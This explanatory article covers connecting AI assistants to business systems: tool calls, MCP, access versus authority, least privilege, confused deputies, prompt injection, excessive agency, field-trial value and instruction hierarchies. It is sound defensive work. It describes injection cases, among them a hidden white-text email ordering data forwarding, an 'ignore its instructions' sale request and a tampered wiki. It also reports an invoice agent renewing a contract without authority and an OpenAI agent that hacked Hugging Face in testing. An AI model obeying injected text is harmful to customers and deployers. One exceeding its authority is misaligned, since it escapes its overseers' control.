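# Connecting AI assistants to operational systems: value, authority and scope of access

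## What does connecting an AI assistant to an operational system involve?

An AI assistant is software built on a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) that carries out requests written in ordinary language. A language model on its own can only return text, so organisations connect assistants to operational systems, which are the systems they run on, such as customer databases, payment services, mailboxes, code repositories and plant controllers. Without such a connection, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps, a person carries them out one by one, and the model has to guess the results because it never receives them. Once connected, the assistant performs the steps itself. An assistant that chooses and takes several steps on its own is called an agent, and the organisation that sets it up, connects it and writes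 its rules is its deployer.

### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical online kitchenware retailer has a support assistant with four tools, which are functions that the model can trigger in other software. One looks up orders, one drafts emails, one sends them, and one issues refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her $42 back.

The host, the software around the model, gives the model her message, the retailer's rules and a description of the four tools. The model plans to find the order, compare it with the returns policy, refund the money and tell the customer. Nothing happens outside the model until it writes a tool call, a structured request that makes another system read, change or send something. A tool call is usually a few lines of text that name an operation and its arguments. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows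 a search call whose only argument is the word "otters". The retailer's first call names the order lookup and the number 48213.

The host executes the call and returns the order record to the model, which may revise its plan. The record shows that the order was delivered four days ago and that the payment was $42. The model then writes a second call to refund $42 on order 48213, giving damaged goods as the reason. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats each such call, whether it reads or writes data, as the moment at which security has to be settled.

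The host attaches a credential to the request because the payment service won't act without one. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that a request is allowed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends keeping credentials out of the text that the model works from. The model can then trigger a refund without being given the key.

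The payment service first authenticates the caller by establishing whose credential came with the call. It then checks authorization, which is whether that caller may perform this operation. In the kettle case, the service confirms that the key is valid, that it covers refunds, and that $42 is no more than the customer paid. It cannot check whether the lid is cracked or whether the retailer's policy requires a photograph first. The model has already decided those points, rightly or wrongly, before sending the call.

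Next, $42 leaves the retailer's account and the order's status becomes "refunded". The last step is the log entry. OpenAI's guide calls for a record of who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. An entry reading only "refund, $42, support key" would show that the money moved but not who requested it.

### The Model Context Protocol

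The retailer could write its own connecting code for each tool. The most common alternative is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to offer tools to models, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server stands in front of a database, mailbox or other system and exposes its tools, each with a unique name and a formal description of the arguments it takes. The host connects to the server and shows the model which tools are available. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to use and when. In the newest version, released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request includes the information a server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer without a record of earlier requests.

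The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the form of the request and leaves most of the protection to whoever builds the host and the server. The specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but according to the MCP guidelines, the protocol itself cannot enforce this. A server on an employee's computer "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), so it starts with whatever access that employee has.

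The fullest count of these tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and action tools, which modify something outside the model. Human validators agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. About half of the tools read data and 36% are action tools, but action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer instead of a single service, drove the rise.

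This study measures use by downloads, and Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download records an installation but not how often the server is called afterwards, and the count misses most of the ready-made connectors inside commercial chat products. Stein cautions that the data may largely show what developers are trying out. Software work accounts for 90% of downloads, and office and administrative work for about 1%. The trend towards acting is therefore well supported for programmers' agents, but it is only a reasonable guess for something like a retailer's support desk.

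### Reading, drafting and acting

"Acting" covers four arrangements that a deployer will want to distinguish. The retailer could let its assistant only read, so that it finds the order and tells a human clerk what the record shows. It could let the assistant draft a reply and complete a refund form, which the clerk then submits under her own login. It could let the assistant act after approval, in which case the software must stop until a person agrees. Or it could let the assistant act alone.

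Drafting and acting after approval look much the same to the clerk, who reads something and presses a button in both cases, but they require different access. An assistant that only drafts doesn't need to be able to send messages or issue refunds, while one that acts after approval has that ability the whole time. Only the approval step restrains it, so it could act without approval if that step can be skipped.

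Such arrangements can be compared by what OpenAI's guide calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the drafting assistant this is a bad draft, provided the clerk reads it, while for the assistant acting alone it is a refund paid to the wrong person. In the case of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, the guide notes that approving each outgoing message does not undo the reading of a sensitive record or close other routes by which the contents might leave. Full independence does not seem to be the norm so far. In a survey of deployers that Stein cites, 68% restrict their agents, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervenes.

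### Access and authority

An assistant's access is what it is technically able to read, change or send, while its authority is what someone with the right to grant permission has allowed it to do. That permission normally comes from a principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf and within whose rights the assistant acts. A single request can have more than one principal. In routine work access and authority coincide, so it is easy to mistake access for proof of authority.

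OpenAI's guide gives an example of access without authority. An agent that processes invoices discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The renewal may pass every technical check, with an approved vendor, an amount within the limit and a payment interface that accepts the call. But renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

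The reverse happens at the retailer if a manager authorises the assistant to refund damaged goods up to $50, while the assistant's key still only lets it view payments. The assistant now has the authority to refund the kettle, but the payment service rejects the request. This mismatch is a nuisance, but it produces an error message on the first attempt. By contrast, an unauthorised renewal looks like any other successful payment and may go unnoticed until somebody reads the contract.

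### Four terms from computer security

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 among their principles for protecting information in computers. The rule is simplest to apply when the job doesn't change. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and an analyst can compare them with the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why the rule is harder to apply to an agent. An agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in the project or in the user's browser session. If it is then asked to summarise the same issue, it needs a different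 set of permissions. Nobody could have specified either set before the request arrived. At the retailer, a question about a delivery date requires access to one order record, and the kettle complaint requires that plus permission to issue one refund of up to $42. A standing credential for every order and every refund would give far more access than either task needs. A credential limited to the single task would fit, if something can reliably work out the task from the customer's message.

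A confused deputy is a program led to use its own access for someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The retailer has the same weakness if its assistant's key opens all orders. When a stranger asks where order 48214 is going, the assistant looks it up. The database receives a valid key and no information about who is asking, so it returns somebody else's home address.

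Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. (Some definitions also include what a user types directly.) An email might include a line below the complaint about the kettle, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last fifty orders to an outside address. The model receives both the retailer's rules and the customer's email as text, and has no dependable way to tell where an instruction came from. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a blanket rule against following outside text would not work, because agents need to follow some of it, such as the documentation for a tool they are using. They distinguish harmful cases from useful ones by the source of the text and how far it changes the task. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, because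 the assistant uses the user's authority to carry out instructions from text that has none.

Blast radius is the harm an assistant could still cause with all enforced limits in place. Written instructions telling the retailer's model never to refund more than $50 do not reduce the blast radius, because a mistaken or manipulated model can break them. If the payment service itself rejects refunds above $50 and stops after twenty a day, the assistant can refund at most $1,000 a day. Neither cap protects the customer records, which the assistant can still read and email to anyone. OpenAI's guide recommends testing capabilities in combination because access to sensitive data and the ability to send information outside the organisation may each look acceptable alone, but together they make disclosure possible.

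### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software weaknesses many security teams use as a checklist. It calls the danger of giving an assistant too much power to act "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whether the cause is an honest mistake, an attack or something else. The entry traces the problem to one or more of three sources: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

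A function is something the tool offers to the model, while a permission is something the system behind the tool will allow. OWASP's example of a permission problem is a tool for reading a database that logs in with an account that can also insert, update and delete. The entry illustrates all three sources with a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail, using an extension that can also send it. A malicious email induces the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this with any one of three measures: an extension that only reads mail, a login limited to reading, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every message. The first two would not have made the assistant less useful, because summarising never required sending. The retailer's assistant is supposed to send emails and pay refunds,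 so the retailer cannot drop those functions and has to look harder at permissions and autonomy.

Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 list. In the newest edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), it is third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the same three causes for the new edition, still called excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

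The new ranking is based on practitioners' judgement and a large body of incident records. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, calls excessive agency the risk on which practitioners and the incident data agree most clearly. Prompt injection ranks first, although it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is hard to test using a public database. The order of the list is better read as a guide to where practitioners think effort should go than as a ranking of how often incidents occur.

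## When does the connection add value?

A connection costs money to build and maintain, produces results that somebody has to check, and exposes the deployer to losses that an unconnected assistant couldn't cause. It adds value when the improvement in the organisation's work is worth more than all of that. Several field experiments have measured such improvements, but few let the assistant take actions.

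### Where the value comes from

Without a connection to the order database, the kitchenware retailer's assistant can explain how returns usually work, but it can't tell the customer with the cracked kettle lid whether her order still qualifies, because that depends on the delivery date. With read access, it can look up the date and tell her.

Missing facts of this kind may also limit the more complex uses of AI in business. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 examined how business customers use its Claude models through a programming interface, and found that complex tasks tended to come with longer inputs. Firms whose information is scattered or unrecorded may therefore struggle to use a model for such work. This is a correlation among one vendor's customers, so it doesn't establish that supplying the missing context would have made the harder tasks succeed. It is consistent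 with the kettle case, where a more capable model would still lack the delivery date.

A connection also saves people from copying information between systems. A clerk with an unconnected assistant looks up the order, pastes the record into a chat window, reads the answer and retypes the amount on the payments page. Each step takes a few seconds, and she could mistype the amount. The saving grows with the number of systems a task involves, so it is small for a question about the returns policy and larger for a refund.

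The remaining gain comes from having the assistant complete tasks instead of only advising on them. "Refund $42 on order 48213" may be a correct answer, but a person or a tool call still has to issue the refund. Completing tasks always requires permission to change something. Better answers require only permission to read, so a deployer can get that part of the value before deciding whether to let the assistant act.

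### Where it fails to appear

Connecting an assistant to a system is seldom worthwhile for rare tasks. If the retailer has three customs disputes a year, a clerk can handle them for less than it would cost to build, test and maintain a connection to the customs service.

Poor data causes a different problem, because an assistant with full access to inaccurate records gives wrong answers quickly. Suppose the warehouse marks parcels as delivered when they leave the depot. An experienced clerk knows this and allows an extra day. The assistant reads "delivered" and tells the customer that her kettle has arrived when it may still be in transit.

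Some outputs take as long to check as to produce. A manager who needs to rely on a summary of a thirty-page supplier contract may have to read the contract to check it, so the summary saves her no time. A proposed refund is quicker to check, because a clerk can compare the amount with the order in seconds.

A bottleneck elsewhere in the process can keep the connection from adding much value. This obstacle is the hardest to spot because every measure of the connected step improves. For example, if returned kettles wait four days for inspection before a refund is issued, an assistant that replies in ten seconds instead of ten minutes brings the refund forward by only about ten minutes.

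### Faster chats at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a four-week trial in January and February 2024 on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers and withheld it from 3,045 others. All of these workers had been in the job for less than a year. The two groups handled about 2.56 million chats about refunds, exchanges, late deliveries and similar problems.

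The assistant drafted two lines at the start of a chat, one identifying the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. The worker could send them with one click, edit them or ignore them. Alibaba had trained the system on past chats, order details and customer information. In the researchers' example, it identifies the status of an exchange request, which implies that it could also read the live order. It could not act on the order. Workers without the assistant could still see the customer's order history in a sidebar, so they lacked only the drafts.

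Access to the assistant shortened the time to identify the problem by 8.2%, or 3.2 seconds, and the whole chat by 1.1%, or 5.7 seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. If each of Taobao's roughly 400,000 daily after-sales chats were 5.7 seconds shorter, customers would spend about 630 fewer hours a day in chats. Workers' paid time would fall by less, because each worker handles between two and three chats at once.

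These averages include many chats in which workers ignored the drafts, since workers used them in only 21.5% of chats. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using the drafts, which was about four times as large. Using them cut the time to identify the problem by 32.3%, shortened the chat by 4.2%, and raised ratings by 0.18 points.

But customers came back with the same problem just as often. Across the trial, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, and the trial was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules about which solutions a worker may offer, which didn't change during the trial. They also note that chats run long because workers need approval for a solution from sellers or internal systems, and a better opening message doesn't shorten that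 wait. The explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because no group of workers received wider authority.

The best-rated workers did worse with the assistant. When Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their earlier ratings, access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Overreliance is an unlikely cause, because the best-rated workers used the drafts least, in 18.3% of their chats on average, compared with 39.3% in the lowest fifth. They also took no longer than others to accept or reject a draft. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these workers handle several chats at once. Using it increased the time they spent away in other chats by an estimated 23.8%, slowed their replies in the later stages, and led more customers to write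 back within ten minutes. The researchers present this explanation as suggestive, and the 23.8% estimate is only weakly significant.

The sizes of these effects also call for some caution. People whose past ratings were unusually high or low tend to drift back towards the average, whatever tool they have. Random assignment makes it possible to remove that drift by comparing workers with and without the assistant within the same fifth. Even so, a gain of 0.81 points is surprisingly large for a tool that drafts two lines and had an average effect of 0.04. Everyone in the trial was also fairly new, so the highest fifth were promising recruits, not veterans. A deployer could still reasonably decide to monitor its best staff separately and let them switch the assistant off.

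### Advice for administrators and sales staff

Advice brought larger gains in a trial where the work was mostly searching through settings. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft agent for administrators who manage sign-in policies, the rules on who may log in to which systems and under what conditions. They recruited 162 administrators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave 79 of them the agent's suggestions. Everyone worked in Microsoft's real administration software, filled with simulated data for a small organisation. The four tasks were to merge overlapping policies, find gaps in a standard set of security policies, plan how to introduce a new policy gradually, and extend existing policies to new users.

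The average score rose from 1.80 to 2.66 out of 4, a gain of 48%. At equal accuracy, the administrators with suggestions needed 43% less time. They gained most in finding missing policies, where the score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both omissions and false alarms. That is still a poor score, so it would be unwise to let such suggestions take effect before someone has read them.

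Microsoft's agent could read the organisation's users and policies. Customers can also let it create new policies on its own, in a mode that only reports what a policy would do until an administrator approves it. The trial did not test that option. Participants saw suggestions and had read-only logins, so nobody changed a live system.

Bono and colleagues acknowledge that a real organisation would add compliance rules, local habits and integration costs, and that freelancers may differ from in-house staff. A language model marked one of the four tasks, and all three researchers work for the company that sells the agent. The trial is good evidence that the suggestions help the person using them, but it doesn't show whether an organisation that deploys the agent ends up with fewer break-ins or fewer locked-out employees.

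A trial at a European technology services firm comes closer to testing the value of company knowledge. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports on 316 employees in 42 teams, studied for three months. One group used an assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, and the other worked as usual. According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a management article about the trial, employees could ask the assistant about customer histories, product specifications, past communications and procedures. The assistant could therefore read company data, but the article mentions no power to change records.

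Employees with the assistant began working with more colleagues and exchanging knowledge more often. According to HCL Review, they gained an average of 7.8 collaboration contacts, against 1.1 in the control group. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the working paper, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. The specialists gained more as sources of knowledge, while the sales staff gained more in the number of projects they carried out, by about 3.6 each according to HCL Review. These figures are second-hand, so only the directions of the effects are safe to rely on.

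The value of these changes to the firm is less clear. A new contact may bring useful advice, but giving it takes up a colleague's time. A count of projects leaves out how large they were, how well they went and whether they made money. One version of the paper attributes the wider networks mainly to the time the assistant frees, and the other to the assistant making collaboration easier. The versions also differ on whether whole teams or individual members were randomly assigned to the assistant. If whole teams were, the trial's effective sample size is closer to 42 than to 316.

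### Seven uses at one online retailer

The gain from an assistant also depends heavily on what was in place before, as experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform show. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven uses of generative AI that the platform tried between September 2023 and June 2024. For each use, the platform randomly assigned consumers or products to either its normal practice or the new one. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the uses. The last two results in the table come from the platform's analysts, who did not report statistical significance.

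| Use of AI | Normal practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Refining search queries | Basic translation of the query | Sales up 2.9% |
| Adding product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, often short or missing | Sales up 2.1% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Standard human-written messages | Sales up 1.6%, not statistically significant |
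| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | Sales down 4.5%, not statistically significant |
| Contesting chargebacks | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Live chat translation | Staff answering in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

Most of the chatbot's 16.3% gain comes from answering customers at all. In further comparisons, Fang and colleagues found that it performed about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot, with a person to take over when necessary, spent 11.5% more than those served by people alone, though the evidence for this figure is weaker. Similarly, the product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of text, but made no significant difference to products with longer descriptions. A retailer that already answers every question within a minute should therefore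 expect much less than 16.3%.

Most of these systems worked without a person approving each output. The chatbot replied to customers on its own, and the notifications came in nearly 2.7 million versions, too many for anyone to have read. The systems acted only in the limited sense of sending and displaying text. Fang and colleagues do not describe the chatbot reading a customer's account or changing an order. The use most like a connected assistant is contesting chargebacks, which are customers' demands that a bank or card company reverse a payment. This work involves analysing the claim, collecting evidence and writing a defence. The agent took it over from outsourced workers, who had used generic templates for most cases. The researchers had no detailed data on this use or one other.

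Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive sales effects add between $4.63 and $5.18 in sales per consumer a year. They included the notifications, whose effect on sales may be zero, and left out the advertisement titles on the grounds that the platform could easily improve them. They also assumed that the effects last all year and can be added together. These figures are sales, not profits, so the cost of the goods and of the AI must still be subtracted. Returns did not rise and customer ratings did not fall, which is some reassurance that the systems weren't leading people to buy things they regretted. One researcher was an employee of the platform and two were its consultants.

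All of these trials compared a group that had an assistant with a group that didn't. None gave both groups the same assistant and connected only one group's to company systems, so the gain from the connection itself remains unmeasured. The evidence is thinnest for the permissions that matter most to the kitchenware retailer. None of the trials measured what a firm gains by letting an assistant issue refunds.

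### More output without more results

An assistant that acts will usually increase some measure of activity, such as replies sent or lines of code written, but the organisation may gain much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this gap in software development, where assistants already have many tools. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Before code becomes a product that people use, somebody has to review it, test it, decide whether to release it and interest customers in it. If those steps take as long as before, the extra code has to wait.

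McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) supports the same conclusion for large companies. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The spread of agents doesn't prove that they raise profits. The flat figure doesn't rule it out either, since it relies on managers' own reports and profits may take years to follow an investment.

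The choice of measure therefore matters before the retailer connects anything. Replies per hour would almost certainly rise. The number of complaints settled without a second message from the customer would be a better test, but judging by Alibaba's trial, that number may not rise.

### A price for each permission

A deployer can put these considerations into one formula:

**Monthly net value = N[p·s − r − (1−p)·c] − F − L**

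Here N is the number of tasks a month and p is the share the assistant completes correctly. Each correct task saves s, each task costs r to review, and each failure costs c to fix. F is the fixed monthly cost of the connection. L is the expected monthly loss from serious incidents, which is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do.

The following figures are hypothetical. The kitchenware retailer's assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month and gets 85% of them right. Each correct task saves $4 of a clerk's time, each failure costs $6, and reviewing each task costs $1. The average task therefore saves $3.40, less $1 for review and $0.90 for failures, which leaves $1.50. That comes to $15,000 a month, or $7,000 after the connection's fixed cost of $8,000 and before subtracting L.

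Each of the earlier obstacles limits a term in the formula. If the other figures stay the same, the $7,000 disappears when the retailer has fewer than about 5,330 tasks a month, when poor data lowers the share of correct results to 78%, or when a review costs $1.70 instead of $1. A bottleneck reduces s, because a minute saved is worth little if the clerk spends it waiting, and the net value reaches zero when s falls to about $3.18. Accuracy deserves the most attention here, since each percentage point is worth $1,000 a month because a correct result both brings a saving and avoids the cost of a failure.

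The retailer is now considering letting the assistant issue refunds. Allowing refunds without a limit would raise the average saving from $4 to $4.50 per correct task, which adds $4,250 a month. It would also create a 0.2% chance each month of a $3 million loss, for instance from a fraud that empties the refund account before anyone notices. The expected loss is $6,000 a month, which is more than the added saving.

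Alternatively, the assistant could issue capped refunds, only against a real order and only up to what the customer paid. A clerk would then handle some refunds, which would reduce the added saving to $3,825. If the chance of an incident is still 0.2% but the damage is limited to $50,000, the expected loss is $100.

| Monthly figures (hypothetical) | No refunds | Unlimited refunds | Capped refunds tied to the order |
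|---|---|---|---|
| Net value without refunds | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Added savings | $0 | $4,250 | $3,825 |
| Added expected loss | $0 | $6,000 | $100 |
| Net value | $7,000 | $5,250 | $10,725 |

Pricing each permission separately shows that unlimited refunds lose $1,750 a month, which profits from the other permissions cover. A retailer that looked only at the total profit of $5,250 a month would miss this loss and might approve unlimited refunds. Separate pricing also shows that the cap in this example costs $425 a month in unfinished work.

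The weak point of the calculation is L. A 0.2% chance each month means one incident in about 42 years. Unlimited refunds would break even at about 0.14%, or one incident in 59 years. No retailer has the records to tell those two rates apart, so the case for or against unlimited refunds rests on a guess. The case for capped refunds is less sensitive to that guess, because the chance of a $50,000 loss could rise to more than 7% a month, or almost one incident a year, before the permission stopped being worthwhile. An expected loss also averages out damage that would arrive all at once. A large company could absorb a $3 million loss, but the same loss might close a small retailer, which should then refuse the permission even if the average outcome looks favourable.

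Some permissions, such as reading customer records and sending email, are more dangerous together than apart. The retailer therefore has to assess each permission by how it would change both savings and losses, given what the assistant can already do, and repeat the assessment whenever it adds another tool.

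## Whose instructions should a connected assistant follow?

A refund cap limits how much the kitchenware retailer's assistant can pay out, but does not determine who may tell it to pay. The assistant may receive conflicting instructions from the retailer's rules, a customer's message, a clerk's note and a supplier's email. The usual solution is to rank these sources by authority. The company that developed the model sets the outer limits, the deployer sets rules within them, and the user directs the work within those rules. Emails, web pages, database records and other material the assistant reads can inform its decisions but have no authority over it.

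In the kettle case, the customer might ask for $80 to make up for her trouble. She is entitled to ask, but the retailer's rule limits a refund to the price paid, so the assistant offers $42. If the order file also contains a supplier's email announcing double refunds for this batch of kettles, the assistant can pass the email on to a clerk but shouldn't act on it by paying $84, because the supplier has no authority over the retailer's money.

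### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI sets out its order of authority, which it calls the "chain of command", in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the text around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and updated the chain of command. The commentator thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition from a year earlier, explains the levels of authority in detail.

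Root rules come first. They are mostly prohibitions, such as on contributing to catastrophic harm, and nobody, including OpenAI, can lift them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or age groups, then the deployer's instructions (OpenAI's term is "developer"), and then the user's. Guidelines, such as those on tone, rank lowest, and context alone can override them. Quoted text, tool results and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. If the retailer's assistant wrongly promised a customer $80 yesterday, that promise doesn't authorize it to pay the $80 today, even if the customer has a legal claim to it.

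To apply the chain, the model gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher one, any that a later instruction at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer authorises a car sales assistant to offer the deals in a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The assistant should refuse even though no rule mentions that price, because the sale would conflict with the purpose of the deployer's instruction.

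A person with authority can delegate some of it to a document. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to carry out the security changes listed on the company's internal wiki. If those changes include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative rights, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask. The employee authorized ordinary security updates, and someone may have tampered with the page since she last read it.

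*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in its current form in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (deployers) and users. They usually receive trust in that order, but the order isn't strict. The document says Claude should treat a deployer much like a fairly trusted employer and follow unusual instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason. A deployer that gives clearly harmful instructions loses some of that trust. Users have protections that a deployer cannot remove. For example, Claude must always be willing to tell them what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

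| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer may change | Defaults at the developer level and below | Claude's defaults, and how far users may change them |
| User may change | Defaults that the deployer leaves open | Defaults that the deployer leaves open |
| Material the assistant reads | No authority unless someone with authority delegates it | Information, not instructions |
| Nobody may change in a conversation | Root rules | A short list of hard constraints |
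| When instructions conflict | The higher level prevails, and at the same level the later instruction | The deployer usually prevails over the user, unless Claude would have to harm or deceive the user against her interests |
| When instructions run out | Infer the intent, and ask before a potentially costly step | Infer what the deployer would most plausibly want |

For an ordinary refund, the two documents lead to the same result. They differ more when a deployer's rule works against the customer, because Anthropic lists specific protections for her and leaves more of the weighing to the model. thezvi describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A deployer can more easily predict the outcome of a ranking of instructions, but judgement may handle unforeseen cases better. The contrast isn't absolute, since OpenAI also asks its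 models to work out what people mean rather than follow instructions mechanically.

In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, from the root level to the user level. This matters to anyone connecting an assistant to a payment service, because a user can now override the principle with an explicit instruction. thezvi regrets the move but reports an answer from Claude Opus that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. Whether or not the move makes a difference, the retailer can write the caution into its own rules, which outrank anything a customer types.

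### Chains with several agents

A single assistant may hand parts of its work to others. The retailer's could pass the kettle refund to a second agent that handles only payments, in which case the payments agent receives its instructions from software and never sees the customer. Surapani and colleagues propose five layers for such chains:

- Layer 0 is the human user, or the person whose data is involved.
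- Layer 1 is the deployer, which chooses the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the main agent that plans the task and hands out the parts.
- Layer 3 consists of the sub-agents that do those parts.
- Layer 4 consists of the databases, mailboxes and payment services that carry out the operations.

Authority passes down the layers and should shrink or stay the same at each step. If the retailer authorises the orchestrator to refund up to $50, the orchestrator cannot authorise the payments agent to refund $60. Surapani and colleagues track information separately because it often moves up the layers. For example, a mailbox at layer 4 carries out the assistant's requests but also supplies text that strangers wrote. Before each tool call, the system should therefore check whether the layers above granted the required authority, and whether the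 material that prompted the call came from a source entitled to prompt it.

Surapani and colleagues' scheme places the user above the deployer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic generally let the deployer prevail. The scheme traces where the authority for an action originates, while the companies' rules determine which instruction the assistant follows. Tracing authority back to the user works well for an assistant that reads an employee's own mailbox, because the access is hers to lend. It works less well for the retailer. The customer can authorise the assistant to look up her order but not to spend the retailer's $42, so a refund needs both her request and the retailer's permission. The scheme comes from a literature review, not a trial, so it is most useful as a checklist for finding the step at which authority was lost.

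OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for such chains. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work within the same limits as the agent that called them and to obey any later order to stop. According to thezvi, the October 2026 version of its rules adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Anthropic tells Claude that when an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, rather than as the approval itself. If the orchestrator tells the payments agent "the manager has agreed to $60", the payments agent still has to check whether she did.

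### How reliably models keep to the order

These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it, and no training covers every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then misbehave in a new situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October update did not close the gap between the Spec and the models' behaviour. The update came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

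OpenAI now publishes test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI says that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. The tests include only a few examples for each rule, so they can reveal a rule that models often break but not a failure that occurs once in a thousand refunds.

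Tests of conflicting instructions give a better idea of the error rate. In *IH-Challenge* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained the small model GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between levels of authority, and its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The remaining failures would still matter at the retailer. If 1% of its 10,000 monthly tasks involved a real conflict, a 5.9% failure rate would mean about six wrong decisions a month. The true number could well be lower, because many of the benchmarks include deliberate attempts to mislead the model and real conflicts may be easier.

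Longer chains of authority seem to be harder for models to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (April 2026) tested models on tasks with up to twelve levels of authority, and even leading models of the time resolved only about 40% of the tasks correctly. Both results suggest that a deployer shouldn't rely on the model alone to distinguish the levels, especially where a mistake costs money, although few deployers need twelve levels and newer models may do better.

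### Permission to pay and authority to commit

A model that ranks its instructions perfectly can still exceed its authority when none of them covers the case. The invoice agent that tried to renew a document-signing subscription had received no conflicting instructions. Its permission to pay approved invoices covered only debts the company had already agreed to, and the renewal would have created a new one.

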